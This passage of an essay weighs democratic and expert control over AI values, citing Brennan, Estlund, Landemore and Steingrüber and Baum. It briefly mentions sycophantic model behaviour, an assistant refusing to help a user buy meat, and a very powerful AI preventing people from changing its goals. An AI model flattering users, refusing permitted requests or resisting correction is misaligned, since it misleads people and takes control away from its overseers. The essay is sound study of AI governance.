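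Deliberation takes time even when an AI model does much of the writing, because participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops (*Habermolt*, 2026). Many people may not want to do this. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation when it was run with AI.

Informing voters also gives power to whoever chooses the information. Tessler, Evans and colleagues want AI systems to supply trustworthy facts, but warn that this could become "cooking the books" by silencing minority views. Debate limits that power by letting each side answer the other, but someone still chooses the sides.

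### Separate models and reversible decisions

Many disputes don't have to be settled for everyone, because people can use different AI models. Suppose an assistant refuses to help you buy meat. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that this is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food, if you can easily use another assistant or buy the meat yourself. But if everyone has to shop through the same assistant, its refusal restricts your freedom. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all have similar values.

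Personalisation helps the person who wants plain criticism when most users want flattery. But it also lets a group that believes antibiotics cure colds have a model that repeats that mistake, and it doesn't protect anyone outside the group. For example, a model for livestock farmers could satisfy every farmer and leave the animals no better off.

Keeping decisions reversible is useful when nobody knows who is right. A developer could let each rule expire after two years unless the public renews it, so that later voters could act on new evidence without a panel overruling the earlier ones. OpenAI, for example, was able to start withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after it began the release. Williams advises staying flexible for the same reason.

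Being able to reverse a decision limits how long a mistake lasts, but not how much harm it does in the meantime. If voters reconsider a rule every two years and have a 20% chance of recognising the mistake each time, it will last ten years on average. Later voters cannot bring back animals that have died. They may also be less likely to notice an error if they grew up with an AI model that repeated it. A very powerful AI might be able to prevent people from changing its goals, so its developers would have to ensure that people could still change them before relying on later votes.

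### Experts or the people affected?

The alternative is to let those who know most decide, which philosophers call epistocracy. Its best-known recent defender, Jason Brennan, argues in *Against Democracy* that people have a right not to be subjected to incompetent decisions. We would not accept a conviction by jurors who had ignored the evidence, and voters, like jurors, hold power over people who can't escape the result. Brennan concludes that giving better-informed people more say could be justified if it produced better decisions.

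One of Masley's examples supports this view. More Americans have a positive than a negative opinion of Jefferson Davis, who led the slaveholding Confederacy in the Civil War. Masley is glad that the leading AI models depart from public opinion here, and expects that they would become much more conservative if people voted on the models' values.

David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what you should eat without having the authority to control your diet. Estlund adds that any test of competence may select people who also share a bias, which could do more harm than their knowledge does good. For example, a panel of AI ethicists might know more moral philosophy than the public but have little idea what it is like to depend on a screen reader.

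Brennan has suggested a way to meet the second objection. Everyone votes, takes a test of basic political knowledge and gives their demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. This keeps every group's share of the electorate and could help with factual errors. But someone must write the test, and no agreed test exists for moral knowledge.

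In *Democratic Reason*, Hélène Landemore defends democracy for the quality of its decisions. She argues that large, inclusive groups can outperform small groups of experts because they bring more ways of looking at a problem, while experts often think alike. This works best when people make different errors and discussion brings out what each person knows. It can fail when everyone starts with the same mistake, as the experiment with the cities shows.

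Steingrüber and Baum apply this dispute to AI. They divide the arguments for democracy into instrumental ones (it gives better results) and non-instrumental ones (it is right whatever the results). One instrumental argument is that people know their own interests better than experts do. Its defenders have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their interests, and show that experts could not learn what those interests are in other ways. Another is the jury theorem, but it can also apply to votes among experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it is hard to combine with the argument that we should use democracy because we don't know whether moral questions have one.

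The main non-instrumental argument for letting everyone affected help choose an AI's values is about coercion. If nobody can prove which values are right, developers who build in their own may be imposing them on people without justification. A democratic process is supposed to provide that justification. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs four claims: that an AI's values can coerce its users, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rule by experts could neither prevent nor justify it.

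They find problems with each. If people can easily switch to a system with different values, they aren't coerced, no matter who chose the values. Experts might also justify their choices with a rule for moral uncertainty that weights an option's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is right. In the earlier farm example, cheap meat gave a net gain of 45 units if animals didn't count and a loss of 955 if they did. At a 20% chance that animals count, the expected result is 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 955, or a loss of 155 units. Cheap meat would be the better choice only if that chance were below 4.5%.

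This is a strong reply to a majority that is confident animals don't matter, because the experts don't have to be sure that animals do. But the experts still have to choose the probabilities and put the different moral views on a common scale, and people who disagree about animals will disagree about those choices too.

The democratic side has a similar problem, because people can also reject the rules of a vote or a discussion. If everyone has to agree, the result may be too vague to guide an AI system, and whoever fills in the details regains the power to impose values on others.

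Steingrüber and Baum report that the philosophers Schuster and Kilov consider existing alignment methods undemocratic, whether developers collect moral judgements from crowds, use RLHF or write a constitution. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the values. The distinction is sound in principle, but RLHF has a built-in voting rule for when annotators disagree, so it partly determines which values are chosen.

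Outside scrutiny could make rule by a few less dangerous, but it is hard to set up. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalled in an interview quoted by Masley that Google created an ethics board of nine outsiders with no legal power to block a technology. The board collapsed within about a week, after protests over a conservative member led others to resign.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and suggest combining them. For example, the public could list the relevant considerations and experts could add any it had missed. The case for experts is strongest where we can check their record, as with the effects of antibiotics, and weakest on how much one person's interests should count against another's, where no comparable record exists. Many real questions, such as the one about caged hens, involve both kinds of issue. Whoever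 decides whether to treat such a question as one kind or the other largely decides who answers it.
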